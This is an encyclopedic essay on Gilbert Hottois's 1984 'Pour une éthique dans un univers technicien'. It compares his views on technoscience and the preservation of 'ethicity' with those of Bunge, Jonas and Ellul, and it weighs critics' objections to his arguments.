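# Gilbert Hottois's "Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien" (1984) and early technoethics

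## Hottois and the first attempts at an ethics of technology, 1971 to 1984

*Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien* ("For an Ethics in a Technical Universe") is a short book by the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019). It came out in 1984, the same year as his longer and better-known *Le signe et la technique* ("Sign and Technique"), in which he argued that modern technology lies beyond the reach of human language and values. In the short book he asked what ethics can still do if that is true.

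Between 1971 and 1984, only a few engineers, theologians and philosophers tried to establish an ethics of technology, and they approached it in very different ways. The Argentinian-Canadian philosopher Mario Bunge named it technoethics, a term that also fits the parallel work of people who never used it.

Hottois studied Romance philology and then philosophy at the Université libre de Bruxelles, where he defended a doctoral thesis in 1976 on the "inflation of language" in contemporary philosophy. According to his colleague Missa (2022), in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois*, he criticized the philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s for overvaluing language and symbols and having nothing to say about science and technology or their possible effects on human beings. Hottois had read science fiction since the age of ten or twelve, and in the last part of the thesis he drew on Stanisław Lem and Arthur C.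 Clarke to discuss how technology might transform the human species.

*Le signe et la technique* condensed that thesis. The Paris publisher Aubier released the 222-page book with a preface by the French social theorist Jacques Ellul (Hottois 1984). The ethics book, which Missa describes as a small volume, came from the university's own press, the Éditions de l'Université de Bruxelles. According to Missa, *Le signe et la technique* addresses the theoretical question of what will become of man in a million years, while the ethics book addresses a practical one, "What are we going to do with man?", which calls for concrete answers soon.

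### Technique and technoscience

Hottois used "technique" in the broad sense that Ellul (1912–1994) had given it. In a note to English readers, which the blog essay *Coming to Grips with Ellul* (2006) reproduces, Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at" and efficient in every field of human activity, not as machines or any particular procedure for reaching an end. A tractor belongs to technique, but so do an aptitude test, an advertising campaign and a method for teaching children to read. This broad sense is harder to see in English than in French. Ellul (2004) complained in *Perspectives on Our Age* that translators render both *technique* and *technologie* as "technology", although he meant different things by them.

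Ellul also held that technique is autonomous, meaning that it develops by its own logic, unaffected by morality. In a lecture text on the French video platform Canal-U, Hottois quotes Ellul as saying that morality judges moral problems and has no place in technical ones. Hottois explains that, on this view, whatever is technically possible will happen, and that technique grows with no aim outside itself while human beings merely carry out that growth.

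"Technoscience" was Hottois's own word for contemporary science in which knowing and making have become one activity. *Technoscience*, an encyclopedia entry he wrote much later, gives the example of mice that researchers have genetically altered to study how certain cancers arise. Such a mouse is at once a living animal, a research model and a patented invention, so there is no useful answer to the question of where the science stops and the application starts. This changes the ethical problem, because one can no longer call the knowledge innocent and morally judge only its later uses.

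Accounts of when the word first appeared differ slightly. Missa finds it, with a hyphen, on page 17 of the 1976 thesis, in a sentence that also contains the word "transhuman". Hottois dates its first important occurrence to the title of his 1978 article "Éthique et techno-science". The two accounts are broadly compatible, since other people would not have noticed a passing use in a thesis. Guchet, in *Les technosciences*, calls Hottois the inventor of the word and says he used it regularly from the mid-1970s. The French philosophers Jean-François Lyotard and Bruno Latour spread it in the 1980s with other meanings. Lyotard tied it to capitalism, and Latour to the networks of people, institutions and machines in which scientists work.

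By Hottois's own account, the 1978 article already linked technoscience to the question "What are we to make of human beings?" Missa attributes nearly the same question to the 1984 ethics book. Hottois's ethics was therefore not an afterthought to his theory of technique, since by 1984 he had been asking the ethical question for at least six years.

### Bunge: moral rules built like engineering rules

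By then a word for the field had existed for some time, in two spellings. The philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham writes in *Technoethics* that the chemical engineer and theologian Norman Faramelli used "technethics" in 1971, when he argued for a general ethics of technology on Christian grounds. Bunge coined "technoethics" in a paper he gave in December 1974 at a symposium at the Technion in Israel and published in the journal *The Monist* in January 1977. Mitcham considers Bunge's use more radical than Faramelli's.

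*Towards a Technoethics* (Bunge 1977) begins with responsibility. A team of engineers designing a factory, for example, cannot satisfy everyone. The management wants profit, the workers want decent conditions, the neighbours want clean air, other engineers want an advanced design, and consumers want useful goods at a fair price. For Bunge, a moral code is a ranking of such interests. A code of private interest puts the management first, and a code of professional interest puts the other engineers first. His code of public interest puts consumers first, followed by neighbours, workers, management and the other engineers. Whoever draws up the plans therefore chooses a code, knowingly or not, and answers for that choice to everyone the factory affects. Bunge does not exempt people who act under orders, because an engineer can refuse, resign, sabotage the project or fight it.

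Bunge thought that moral philosophers were of little help to an engineer deciding how to choose, because they had ignored the problems that science and technology pose. He proposed that ethics should instead learn from engineering, specifically from how engineers arrive at rules.

In his example, an engineer who has to design a power plant starts from a scientific law of the form "if M, then G and S", where M is a means, G a goal and S a side effect, rather than from the command "Let electric power be!" For a coal-fired plant, the law might be "if the town burns coal here, it will get electricity and dirty air". This statement is true or false, but it is not an instruction. Somebody then adds a valuation. The townspeople may want the electricity more than they mind the dirty air, or the reverse. The law and the valuation together yield a rule, either "to get electricity and dirty air, burn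 coal" or "to avoid them, don't".

That is a "grounded" rule. Mitcham contrasts it with ungrounded rules, which are either irrational or rest on experience that nobody has systematized. One can challenge a grounded rule by showing that the chemistry is wrong or by disputing the valuation. A bare "thou shalt not" cannot be challenged in either way. Bunge concluded that a rational moral rule has exactly the structure of a technological one, and that ethics could become a branch of technology.

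He also tried to make the weighing exact. Let *m* be the value of the means, *g* that of the goal, *s* that of the side effect (negative if it does harm), and *f* the value of the law that connects them. Bunge assumes that a thing and its opposite have values that cancel out, and that the values of different things add up. He reads "if M, then G and S" as "either not M, or G and S". This gives *f* = −*m* + *g* + *s*, which he rearranges:

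*m* + *f* = *g* + *s*

In words, the means plus the knowledge equal the goal plus the side effect. Bunge concluded from this that one should assess a goal only together with its side effects, use only worthy means and the best knowledge, and avoid any action whose output fails to balance its input.

The algebra does not support that last piece of advice. If the equation is a theorem, output always balances input, so the advice rules nothing out unless *f* can be measured separately, and Bunge gives no way to do that. His assumptions also assign "G and S" the same value as "G or S", which can't be right for anyone who wants the electricity without the smoke. He admits that his structure is too coarse to distinguish "and" from "or", and he promises a better one.

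The idea of a grounded rule still holds despite all this, since it needs only a law and a valuation. The valuation is the problem. Bunge wanted objective values instead of mere preferences, but his axioms cover only how values combine, not what a clean river is worth or who gets to decide. His views on who should decide are in tension. He gives the affected community a right to veto a project, but he also welcomes "global technocracy", the rule of experts in all fields, as a promise rather than a threat, particularly if the experts answer to the public.

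### Jonas: a limit for the sake of the future

Bunge had wanted to replace commandments with conditional rules, but the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas added a commandment in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979. According to Gnahy in *Hottoisian Accompaniment of Technoscience*, Jonas argues that people now living have obligations to future generations and that the task of ethics is to limit human action accordingly. His imperative is to act so that the effects of our action are "compatible with the permanence of an authentically human life on earth".

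Jonas judges an action by its effects, whereas Kant, in the categorical imperative, judged it by whether one could will its principle as a law for everyone. The words "compatible with" make Jonas's imperative a minimum requirement, which leaves people free to pursue whatever they like so long as human life can go on. This requirement is his sharpest disagreement with Bunge, who counts all benefits and harms in one sum, so that a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. For Jonas, no amount of electricity could justify endangering the future of humanity.

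The difficult word is "authentically". Without it, the imperative would require only that some descendants of ours survive. With it, one needs to know which changes to human beings would leave a life authentically human and which would not, and the formula itself does not say. For pollution or nuclear war this hardly matters, since everyone can recognise the loss. It matters a great deal for techniques that alter human beings themselves, and those were the ones that interested Hottois. (He later criticised Jonas on other grounds as well.)

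### Ellul: who is supposed to be in charge?

Ellul contributed an essay in 1983, "The Search for Ethics in a Technicist Society". Its title is close to that of Hottois's book of the following year, and the two men certainly followed each other's work. Ellul wrote the preface to Hottois's *Le signe et la technique*, and Hottois (1984), *La tyrannie technicienne dans l'oeuvre de J. Ellul*, is recorded as an unpublished paper from a conference in Caen.

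In his essay, Ellul mostly attacks the usual ways of thinking about the problem. *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, reproduces long extracts. One common proposal is that society should subordinate technical means to human ends. Ellul replies by distinguishing three things that people call ends: ideals such as justice or freedom, goals such as those of a nation, and immediate objectives such as the problem a researcher is trying to solve. Technique, he says, develops according to objectives, rarely and accidentally in relation to goals, and never for the sake of ideals. A theologian or philosopher who asks specialists to drop a line of research for the sake of some value has no influence on them.

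"Never" is too strong, since a single project that scientists gave up on moral grounds would refute it. But Ellul has another argument that does not depend on it. Even if people ought to master technique, his answer to who should impose the ends is "No one knows." He argues that most politicians cannot grasp technique, and that each specialist understands only a tiny part of it and each citizen uses only a tiny part. "Councils of the Wise", in his experience, chiefly demonstrate their own importance.

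Bunge had recognized that no single specialist could cope with a large project, and he recommended teams of experts under public scrutiny. That is a reasonable answer for a dam or a power plant. Ellul would object that the ethical problem concerns the technical system as a whole and cannot be settled one object at a time. Whether one finds this convincing depends on whether one believes that technique forms a single system. Someone who sees only many separate technologies can accept Bunge's proposal.

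Ellul's last point is that the people who are supposed to redirect technique have grown up inside it. Their schooling prepares them for technical jobs, and their work, news, television and computer games have shaped them too, so they cannot judge technique independently. Some moralists, he adds, no longer judge it at all. They treat adaptation to technique as the standard of good conduct, and old beliefs and feelings as obstacles to clear away.

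Ellul called instead for a change in habits and values as a whole, through an existential ethics or a new ontology (a new account of what there is). He called this alternative non-power, which means choosing not to do everything one can. His posthumous book *Theology and Technique* (2024), drawn from drafts of the 1970s, has the subtitle *Toward an Ethic of Non-Power*. His article of early 1983 on Christianity, nature and freedom was later reprinted in a collection as "The Choice of Non-Power", according to Qadri's *Bibliographie de Jacques Ellul (1912-1994) depuis 1935 jusqu’en 2022* (2025).

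If technique has shaped everyone so thoroughly, it is unclear where anyone would find the independence to renounce power. Ellul's answer seems to be religious. Rognon (2024) explains that Ellul placed technique in the order of necessity and Christian ethics in the order of freedom, and that by freedom he meant liberation in Christ. That may be enough for a believer, but a secular philosopher who accepted Ellul's picture of technique would have to look for the independence elsewhere or do without it.

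Bunge, Jonas and Ellul all thought that inherited morality was inadequate for judging the new powers of technology. In rebuilding it, each relied on something he expected technology to leave intact. Bunge relied on people with values to feed into the rules, Jonas on a recognisably human life to protect, and Ellul on a freedom that comes from outside the technical system. Hottois was less sure that anything like these would survive once human beings themselves became material for technique.

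## Why Hottois thought technology escapes human measure

Hottois gave his reasons for this doubt in *Le signe et la technique*. The book has four parts. The first is about signs, the second about why technique has no place among them, the third about technique as a realm of its own, comparable to the living world, and the fourth about ethics. The first three make up his diagnosis, which begins with philosophers.

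### The inflation of language

Hottois saw interest in language as the most distinctive feature of twentieth-century philosophy. British and American philosophers openly took the analysis of language as their task. In Germany, Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer came to treat interpretation as the basic human relation to the world, and in France, Jacques Derrida and others turned philosophy into writing about texts. In *L'inflation du langage et la dissociation du sens dans la philosophie contemporaine*, a lecture that draws on his books of 1979 to 1984, Hottois (1986) called this an inflation because words multiplied while their connection to things weakened.

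The French philosopher Goffi gives an example in *Gilbert Hottois, penseur de la technique* (1988). A physicist says that heat causes a metal bar to expand. A philosopher of the new kind asks what the physicist means by "cause" instead of looking for a deeper cause. This philosopher is still connected to the metal bar indirectly, through the physicist's statement. Hottois thought that Heidegger's successors had lost even this indirect connection, because if the world itself is a text or a conversation, commentary leads only to more commentary.

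Hottois still wanted philosophers to think about language. He thought that language, when it works well, both refers to things and shapes how we see them. "Morning star" and "evening star", for example, both refer to Venus but present it differently. He compared language to a liana, a supple vine that ties human beings to the world. Words become mere labels if the vine stiffens, and drift off like balloons if it snaps. He said that philosophers who dwelt in this detached language were in a "golden prison".

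Hottois thought philosophers had no alternative, because scientists had taken over the subjects philosophers used to discuss, and technique had begun to alter the speaking animal itself. Philosophers responded by shutting technique out. Hottois called this "foreclosure", a term from psychoanalysis, and described philosophy as schizophrenic, though he added that he meant this at least metaphorically.

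He also called the explanation a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mostly a matter of timing. The Belgian philosopher Jean Ladrière gave a rival account in his preface to Hottois's 1979 book. Vacca (2008), in *L'accompagnamento filosofico alle tecnoscienze*, a University of Padua thesis, reports Ladrière as saying that modern philosophers had looked for the foundation of knowledge in the human subject, in an all-embracing system, in pure experience and in logic, and that all these routes led them to language. On this account, philosophers could have arrived there without any push from technology. Little else in Hottois's diagnosis depends on the explanation, since technique could escape human measure whatever had led philosophers to focus on language.

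### Speaking and operating

Hottois's argument depends much more on his contrast between signs and technique. People can give a forest meaning by calling it sacred or telling stories about it, but this does not physically change it. They can also change the forest itself by felling it, replanting it or altering its trees' genes, whatever it means to anyone. Hottois calls this second relation operative.

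The contrast is sharpest when people apply technique to one another. In psychoanalysis, the patient talks, the analyst listens and interprets, and any benefit comes through speech. Hottois contrasts this with drugs, surgery and electrical stimulation of the brain, which can directly raise or lower pain, pleasure, aggression and docility.

Goffi develops the point with the example of phencyclidine (PCP), a veterinary anaesthetic that became a street drug. According to a 1984 medical article he quotes, doctors cannot clinically distinguish the state it induces from schizophrenia with a sudden onset. Both conditions seemed to involve a disturbance of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, and doctors hoped the resemblance would soon help them understand schizophrenia. For the analyst, a neurotic patient at least has a destiny, which has a meaning, whereas regulating dopamine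 is only chemistry.

Goffi adds that the chemical route is far more effective than the symbolic one, but his example does not support this. He compares a drug's ability to cause a psychosis, not cure one, with the treatment of neurosis, a different condition. The example does support the weaker claim, which is all Hottois needs, that one can change how people think and feel without persuading them of anything.

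Doctors also use language to name the illness, explain the treatment and decide that the patient needs it. In *Le progrès*, an essay that restates much of the 1984 diagnosis, Hottois (1990) accepts that signs and technique constantly interact, and remarks that the conquest of the Moon owed as much to powerful symbols as to technology. But he insists that they act differently, because a symbol moves only someone who understands it, while a drug works even on a patient who understands nothing.

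Hottois extended the contrast to science. Ancient scientists, he says, asked what things are, and hoped to see the answer and put it into words. Modern scientists brought in experiment and mathematics, both of which he counts as operative. Experimenters observe nature through instruments. Mathematicians transform signs according to rules without having to picture what the signs stand for, which is why Leibniz called such thinking "blind". In an example of his that Vacca reports, particle physicists speak of waves and particles as though one could imagine them, but their real access to them is through apparatus and calculation. Hottois therefore uses the word "technoscience" to show that such operations are part of science itself.

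### Three things Hottois denied

All this is compatible with the ordinary view that technique is a tool, even if a very powerful one. In *Technics, Ethics, and the Question of Phenomenology*, Capurro (1987) grouped the assumptions behind that view into three postulates and opposed one of Hottois's theses to each.

Hottois rejects the anthropological postulate, which places modern technique within the human world, as a product of culture rather than of cosmic or biological evolution. He argues that technique continues the process by which the cosmos produces new things, and that this process lies outside human language and reason. He also rejects the instrumental postulate, that human beings can use technique to dominate nature, arguing that technique grows blindly, by trying out combinations. He rejects the theoretical postulate, that people can understand technique through a theory, even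 if they have only begun to work one out. In his view, technique changes by leaps, as species do when they mutate, so no continuous, rational account can describe it.

Hottois calls the first two postulates together anthropologism, and the version he attacks is subtler than the observation that a car is a means of transport. The best example comes from Marxists, who hold that history gradually realises what human beings essentially are, and that technique is its main aid because it overcomes scarcity. On this view, technique serves humanity as a whole by helping it become fully itself.

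Measuring technology by human beings requires a human essence that stays fixed while technique serves it. Goffi quotes Hottois's answer from page 33 of the ethics book, so it belongs to both works of 1984. Hottois argues that human beings can be the measure of technoscience only if it does not affect them, and it is acquiring the power to modify human nature. *Le signe et la technique* lists the kinds of alteration he had in mind, including interventions in conception and death, new ways of learning, manipulated experience and the cyborg. Goffi imagines a treatment that stops ageing for good. He suggests that people who had taken it would find most philosophy from Plato's *Phaedo* to Heidegger's *Being and Time* as impenetrable as a rock formation is to someone who knows no geology, because they would no longer share the experience that philosophy is about.

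The argument is strong against anyone who expects human nature to guide technique for ever. It is weaker against people who have to decide now, because they can still judge a proposed alteration by what they are today. To answer them, Hottois would have to add that their judgement makes no difference to what happens, and that claim depends on his account of how technique grows.

### Growth by mutation

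Hottois, as quoted by Vacca, described technical growth as "a combinatorial proliferation" heading in every direction. In his view, new devices and methods arise because existing ones make them possible, and people supply the purpose afterwards. People usually picture the reverse, with an inventor who has a purpose and looks for the means. Hottois follows Ellul here, who held that people merely carry out technical growth.

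Hottois therefore places human history between two kinds of evolution. Biological evolution, which had no goal, produced an animal that speaks. In the history that followed, this animal changed itself through language and culture. Hottois compares this change to metamorphosis, in which a caterpillar becomes the butterfly it already was potentially. Techno-evolution comes after history and resembles mutation, because what emerges need not have existed in any form beforehand. Goffi observes that nobody at the end of the Pliocene could have said what evolution would make of the upright bipeds on the steppe. For the same reason, nobody can now answer the book's question about human beings in a million years.

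The analogy is imperfect. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful, and natural selection then removes most of the harmful ones. But engineers choose what to try, and investors and governments choose what to pay for, usually with some result in view, even if the sum of their choices has no purpose. Hottois can give up much of the analogy and still keep the conclusion, because nobody, however thoughtful or well-intentioned, can foresee the results of research that hasn't been done yet.

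Hottois calls this future "black transcendence" and describes it (p. 158) as the blind and mute engendering of the future. It is transcendent because it lies beyond everything humans can take in through language, and black because it offers no light, purpose or promise, unlike the God of the theologians. Earlier cultures had names for whatever exceeded their symbols, such as God or Being, and Vacca explains that "the future" now plays that part. She also reports that Hottois warned against treating technique as a demon. A demon has intentions and speaks, so it is still reassuringly like a human.

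Some people find black transcendence attractive and want humanity to plunge into the technical future without reservations. Goffi objects that declaring this future to be humanity's destiny gives technique a meaning again, which brings back the anthropologism that the enthusiast claims to have left behind. To be consistent, the enthusiast would have to embrace technique silently. Hottois recognised how radical the attitude was, but he rejected it.

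### "Everything is possible"

This view contains two different claims, a description and a command. The description, familiar from Ellul, is that whatever is technically possible tends to happen. Capurro renders the command as "If something can be made, it should be made." Hottois calls the command an-ethical, not simply immoral, because it takes no account of morality. Unlike every earlier theory and moral code, it excludes nothing. Goffi points out that Hannah Arendt took "everything is possible" to be the basic belief of totalitarianism.

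Neither claim implies the other. Something is not right just because it will happen. And if every possible technique were certain to come about, there would be no point in commanding people to bring it about, since they could not avoid doing so. An imperative also requires someone to obey it.

The description is hard to test in the form Goffi gives it. In his version, if a certain alteration of human beings is possible, people will carry it out. If it is impossible, other, more radical alterations are possible, and people will carry those out instead. Because the claim has no time limit, a technique that people have not yet used cannot count against it. The catalogue of techniques in *Le signe et la technique* does not establish the claim either. It shows that people can do more and more to one another, but it could hardly include the possibilities that nobody pursued.

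Hottois's 1979 book offers better support. *L'inflation du langage selon Gilbert Hottois* (Robert, 1982) reproduces a passage from it in which Hottois argues that researchers can no longer find out what is possible by theory alone and have to try it. Biologists, for instance, must manipulate genes to make progress in basic research. On this argument, curiosity itself pushes towards realising the possible, because forbidding the trial also means giving up the knowledge. This explains a strong pressure but does not show that nobody can resist it.

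Critics denied that technique develops by itself. Hottois's Canal-U lecture *La technoscience* summarises the case made by social philosophers of the Frankfurt School and the sociologists who followed them in the 1980s. They held that people always intend and plan technical development, through politics, economics and law. In their view, talk of autonomy suits the minority who profit from this development, because nobody can blame them for something that seems fated. Jürgen Habermas, the best-known of these philosophers, called the thesis of autonomous technical progress obviously false.

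Habermas had considered the prospect of self-regulating systems of humans and machines in which language no longer guided behaviour, and dismissed it as a fantasy. In the 1990 essay Hottois answered that Habermas seemed to be concluding that this could not happen because it must not happen. Hottois thought that people were acquiring the means to carry out just such fantasies. That is a fair reply to the claim that the worst is impossible, but it doesn't show that the worst is inevitable.

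In the same essay, Hottois wrote that people try and realise everything possible at a given stage of technical development. A few pages later he conceded that an autonomous techno-evolution using humanity as a mere instrument does not exist, although it corresponds to a real tendency of technoscience, and that human beings remain its driving force. He added that the an-ethical imperative exists because human beings have a desire that answers to it. In a much later chapter, also called *Technoscience* (2018), he went further and described technoscientific research as the work of a "plural subject" in need of a moral conscience.

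It is thus plausible that possible techniques tend to be realised, but unproven that they always are. The concession also changes who the imperative is for. If it expresses something people want, one can argue with them about it.

### Goffi's objection

Goffi admired the book and said that he criticized its account of science almost with regret. Hottois refuses to divide the philosophers' old territory between scientists, who would describe the world, and technicians, who would bring new possibilities into it. To those who say that theory survives in pure research, he replies that the purity of this research is mathematical, and that mathematics is the manipulation of blind signs. He concludes that since scientists calculate, and calculation is a kind of manipulation, nothing in science remains outside the operative.

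Goffi recognises this as instrumentalism, the view that a physical theory is a mathematical device for predicting experimental results and does not describe or explain anything. Hottois needs this view, but other philosophers have good reasons to reject it. A theory can explain a great deal without predicting much, and Darwin's theory of evolution is the standard example. Goffi also takes an objection from Bunge, that under instrumentalism theories would not be about anything and would serve only to store and convert data. The realism of Bunge and Karl Popper, which holds that theories refer to real things, is at least a serious rival. If theories were bare formalism, nobody could explain them to the general public, yet people evidently do.

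The conclusion goes to the centre of the book. If science differs from technique even in principle, one cannot strictly speak of technoscience.

Hottois could answer the point about popular science, since he regarded the physicists' waves and particles as metaphors that only seem to give access to what the mathematics handles. That answer may work for quantum physics, but it does not fit Darwin's theory, which can be stated in plain words with hardly any mathematics. Hottois also cannot treat Darwin's theory as a mere instrument. In the 1990 essay he accuses philosophers of being "creationists" and pre-Darwinians who ignore humanity's real origin in a process without meaning. He can say this only if the theory of evolution is true of what happened before anybody could speak. His case against anthropologism therefore requires the realism that his account of science excludes.

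Hottois had expected objections to the idea that neither mathematics nor technique is a kind of language. Robert quotes him in 1979 as offering it as a "hypothesis", against which one could bring many arguments. Robert replied that it is perhaps too easy to say that mathematics is not a language, and that anyone who discusses the operative has to use words.

Hottois later wrote more cautiously about technoscience. His encyclopedia entry *Technoscience* defines it by the "strong interactions" between science and technology in contemporary research, and says that the distinctions between theory and practice "become blurred". He admits that most scientists and philosophers of science still regard technology as external, an application of scientific progress. He traces the idea of technoscience back to Francis Bacon, for whom knowledge of causes gives people the power to intervene. Someone who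 works out the function of a gene in order to make a medicine learns about the gene and also gains power over it. This does not require instrumentalism, since the intervention may well succeed because the theory is true.

In this form the concept survives Goffi's objection, though some scholars remained unconvinced. Loeve and Bensaude-Vincent (2018), in *Toward a philosophy of technosciences*, report that many in France use the word for the contamination of science by management and capitalism, while others use it for research that blurs boundaries, such as the one between living beings and machines. But the weaker definition makes the argument of 1984 harder to defend. Science and technology can interact strongly only if they still differ in some way. And if scientists both explain and calculate, then human language can still make some sense of the technical world, and Hottois cannot rule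 out in advance that somebody will find the theory of technique he thought impossible.

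## The argument of the ethics book, premise by premise

The practical question that Missa finds in the ethics book is what we are going to make of human beings. People answer it whether they mean to or not, though they can leave the question about human beings in a million years unanswered. A clinic that offers a new treatment answers part of the practical question, and so does a parliament that bans one.

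In his 1979 book, Vacca reports, Hottois asked what man will do with man and wondered whether ethics was still the right category for the question. Ethics belongs to the human world, so anyone who treats the question as ethical may already have decided it in favour of human beings as they have always been. In 1984 he accepted that bias and tried to defend it.

### The measure argument

One can set out the argument of the ethics book in four steps:

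1. If human beings are to be the measure of technoscience, technoscience must not affect them.
2. Technoscience has acquired the power to modify and manipulate human nature, and this power is growing.
3. So human nature cannot serve as a fixed standard for judging technoscience.
4. Yet the technoscientific world shows a moral sensibility, which centres on these very powers, and ethics can start from it.

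Hottois states the first two steps on page 33, in the passage that Goffi quotes, and the third follows from them. The fourth comes from Missa's summary, according to which Hottois observed a moral sensibility in "technoscientific consciousness". Missa does not say what Hottois built on this observation, so the idea that ethics can start from it is an inference from the book's title and its practical question. Part of the diagnosis also appears in the ethics book, where Goffi finds the claim about mathematics on page 12.

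The first premise is too strict. Until 1960 the standard metre was a metal bar near Paris, and metal expands when it gets warm. Physicists could still use the bar because they specified its length at the temperature of melting ice and had thermometers to check the temperature. A standard can therefore change, as long as someone can track the change by other means. Hottois could accept this correction, since nobody has an independent way to track changes in human nature. Any such change would also affect the people who would have to notice it.

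Schooling and religion are a harder case for Hottois, because they also change people, sometimes deeply, yet people still judge schools and churches. He therefore has to explain why technique is different. According to Vacca, he answers in *Le signe et la technique* that an ideology, however dangerous, is reversible, whereas technoscience produces irreversible mutations. But a sedative wears off by morning, and nobody can undo a massacre. The best case for treating some techniques differently from culture is that they could remove the ability to condemn things. The grandchildren of fanatics can come to condemn the fanaticism because they have inherited that ability. If a technique removed it, nobody would be left to regret the loss. This argument covers far fewer techniques than Hottois's general talk of mutation suggests.

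There is also a small gap between the second step and the third. Hottois requires that technoscience not *affect* human beings, then points out that it has the *power* to affect them. That power can exist without being used. To conclude that human nature has already failed as a standard, he would have to add that people will use the power, which is the claim about technical growth that he never proved. But the third step claims only that nobody can count on human nature staying fixed, and the power alone is enough to support that.

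The fourth step introduces a different kind of fact, that people who can alter human beings are uneasy about doing so. People have also been uneasy about vaccination and lending money at interest, so Hottois still had to explain why this particular unease deserves respect. He returned to the subject in English in 1987, in the essay *Technoscience*, whose subtitle sets "nihilistic power" against "a new ethical consciousness". The essay set out to distinguish several ways in which contemporary science and technology are linked to ethics. In 1984, by contrast, Hottois had opened the last section of *Le signe et la technique* with a chapter called "Technique outside ethics". The two positions are compatible if conscience belongs to the people who practise technique rather than to technique itself.

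### What Hottois wanted to protect

Hottois gives his fullest explanation in that last section, "Between Sign and Technique". Neither Missa nor Goffi attributes what follows to the ethics book, so it belongs only to *Le signe et la technique*, though it fits the four steps well.

Hottois begins with what would happen if people obeyed the an-ethical imperative without limit. In a passage on page 148 that Missa quotes, he writes that this can only lead humanity out of ethics, into a universe where moral experience no longer exists, because one of the things people could do is reconstruct the species. The reasoning holds, although "can only" sounds exaggerated for a mere possibility. If people do everything they can, and they can make beings without a moral sense, then sooner or later they will make them. The imperative therefore needs some limit, but the argument doesn't establish where that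 limit should be or whether any given technique is dangerous.

Hottois proposes to protect ethicity, the capacity for moral experience. He rejects the more usual proposal, to do only what is good for human beings, as anthropologism. A Catholic and a utilitarian who disagree about embryo research both have ethicity, but someone whom a brain implant had made incapable of caring about the question would not. Goffi notes that Hottois defends no particular ethics and tries to preserve the possibility of having one. Vacca explains that the rule has to be restrictive because technique does not limit itself. It forbids some actions but sets no goal.

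Hottois held that the choice to keep ethicity has no philosophical foundation. He could not derive ethicity from humanity, or humanity from ethicity, because in his view the two arose together. Nor could he appeal to God or the purpose of history without going back to the symbols that technique escapes. He thought the choice comes from love, which he counted as neither a symbol nor a technique. Capurro describes this love as the decision to respect and help each other and to treat the other person as a neighbour. Hottois thought love was the only force that could counterbalance technique.

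He also warned against turning love into a theology, a temptation he called "white transcendence" and thought Christianity especially likely to encourage. Hottois kept the love of one's neighbour without a theological guarantee, whereas Ellul, who wrote the book's preface, based his own resistance to technique on faith in Christ.

Without the guarantee, however, it's hard to see why affection should be beyond the reach of technicians, who on Hottois's own account can alter feelings directly. If love is a feeling that living bodies have, it is as open to manipulation as the human nature that Hottois refused to use as a standard. He can say only that love exists and moves people now, which may be enough to get them to act while they still can.

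Love is the motive in this ethics, and prudence, its chief virtue, is the method. Capurro explains prudence as awareness that the situation is ambivalent and that nobody knows in advance what is definitely good for humanity. The prudent person neither tries everything nor claims to be in control. Hottois called this prudence "cosmic" because the future of a species depends on it.

Hottois also had an argument for prudence that does not depend on love, which Vacca summarises from pages 181 and 182. A short burst of technical change could stop cultural evolution without replacing it. People would lose their power to invent symbols, and with it the dreams and ambitions that drive technical growth. Humanity would then be a dead branch of evolution, and technique would stop as well. This should worry even someone who cares only about the technical future. The argument holds only while technique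 depends on people, and Hottois refused to promise that it always will.

Hottois was more definite than Ellul about who should exercise this prudence. He chose politicians because they win and keep power with words and exercise it with technical means. He thought a government of pure technicians, the "global technocracy" that Bunge had welcomed, would have no culture or history. But the skill that qualifies politicians for the task, using words as instruments, is close to the manipulation he feared. Ellul's complaint that most politicians do not understand technique also remains unanswered.

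### The resemblance to Jonas

In Goffi's statement of Hottois's criterion, safeguarding ethical sensibility means maintaining "an authentically human life on earth", which is almost exactly the wording of Jonas's imperative. Hottois could have taken it from Jonas, whose book had been out in German for five years and appeared in English in 1984. But Goffi does not mention Jonas, and neither does Capurro in his account of the 1984 ethics. Vacca traces Hottois's citation of the imperative to *Le paradigme bioéthique* (1990). It is therefore unproven that Hottois drew directly on Jonas in 1984, and the wording may be Goffi's own.

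Hottois and Jonas disagreed about foundations. Hottois (1994), in *Une analyse critique du néo-finalisme dans la philosophie de H. Jonas*, reconstructs how Jonas tried to prove that humanity must continue. Only what exists can have value, so existence is better than nothing. Living things pursue ends, so purposes exist in nature and are not merely a human invention. Evolution leads up to human beings, who are therefore valuable whether or not they value themselves. On this view humanity is complete as a species, and only individuals still have to develop. Hottois concludes that the whole argument is meant to forbid man to "touch" man.

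Hottois distrusted the politics of Jonas's position as much as its metaphysics. Leaders who believe they have an absolute proof of what is good for humanity need no further justification, but anyone who admits that the choice for humanity has no foundation has to persuade people. Hottois thought Jonas was addressing an elite of the first kind, over the heads of the public.

This advantage has a drawback. In the same article, Hottois describes the doubt that Jonas had to overcome, that humanity may not be worth the trouble and may be free to destroy or transform itself if it wants to. Jonas offers an argument in reply, but Hottois can only say that people who love one another do not want such an end, which gives a person who feels no such love no reason to agree.

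Gnahy reports a charge from 1996 that Jonas had passed off an ethics of conviction as one of responsibility. In Max Weber's distinction, people with an ethics of conviction refuse to betray a principle, while people with an ethics of responsibility consider how their actions will affect others. Hottois's 1984 position has elements of both. Prudence is concerned with consequences, but he names no consequence that would make him give up ethicity itself.

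### A treatment that stops ageing

Goffi's imaginary treatment, which permanently stops ageing, raises the question of whether people who took it would lose their ethicity. It is a useful test because it is neither obviously monstrous nor obviously harmless.

Goffi suggests that Hottois may have wanted to preserve what the philosopher Karl Jaspers called limit situations, the unavoidable situations, such as death, suffering, struggle and guilt, in which people discover what they are. The treatment would change one of them, since people would no longer die of old age. They would still die by accident or violence, lose friends and wrong each other. Death might even become more terrible, because a person killed at thirty could have lost a thousand years. On this reading the treatment is suspect, but it would hardly end moral life.

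Vacca presents ethicity as simply the ability to choose in the light of a moral sense. If that is all it is, the treatment seems harmless. Goffi may be right that ageless people would find Plato's *Phaedo* impenetrable, but people can be moral without understanding it. A four-year-old who doesn't know that she will die one day can already protest that it's unfair when her brother gets the bigger piece.

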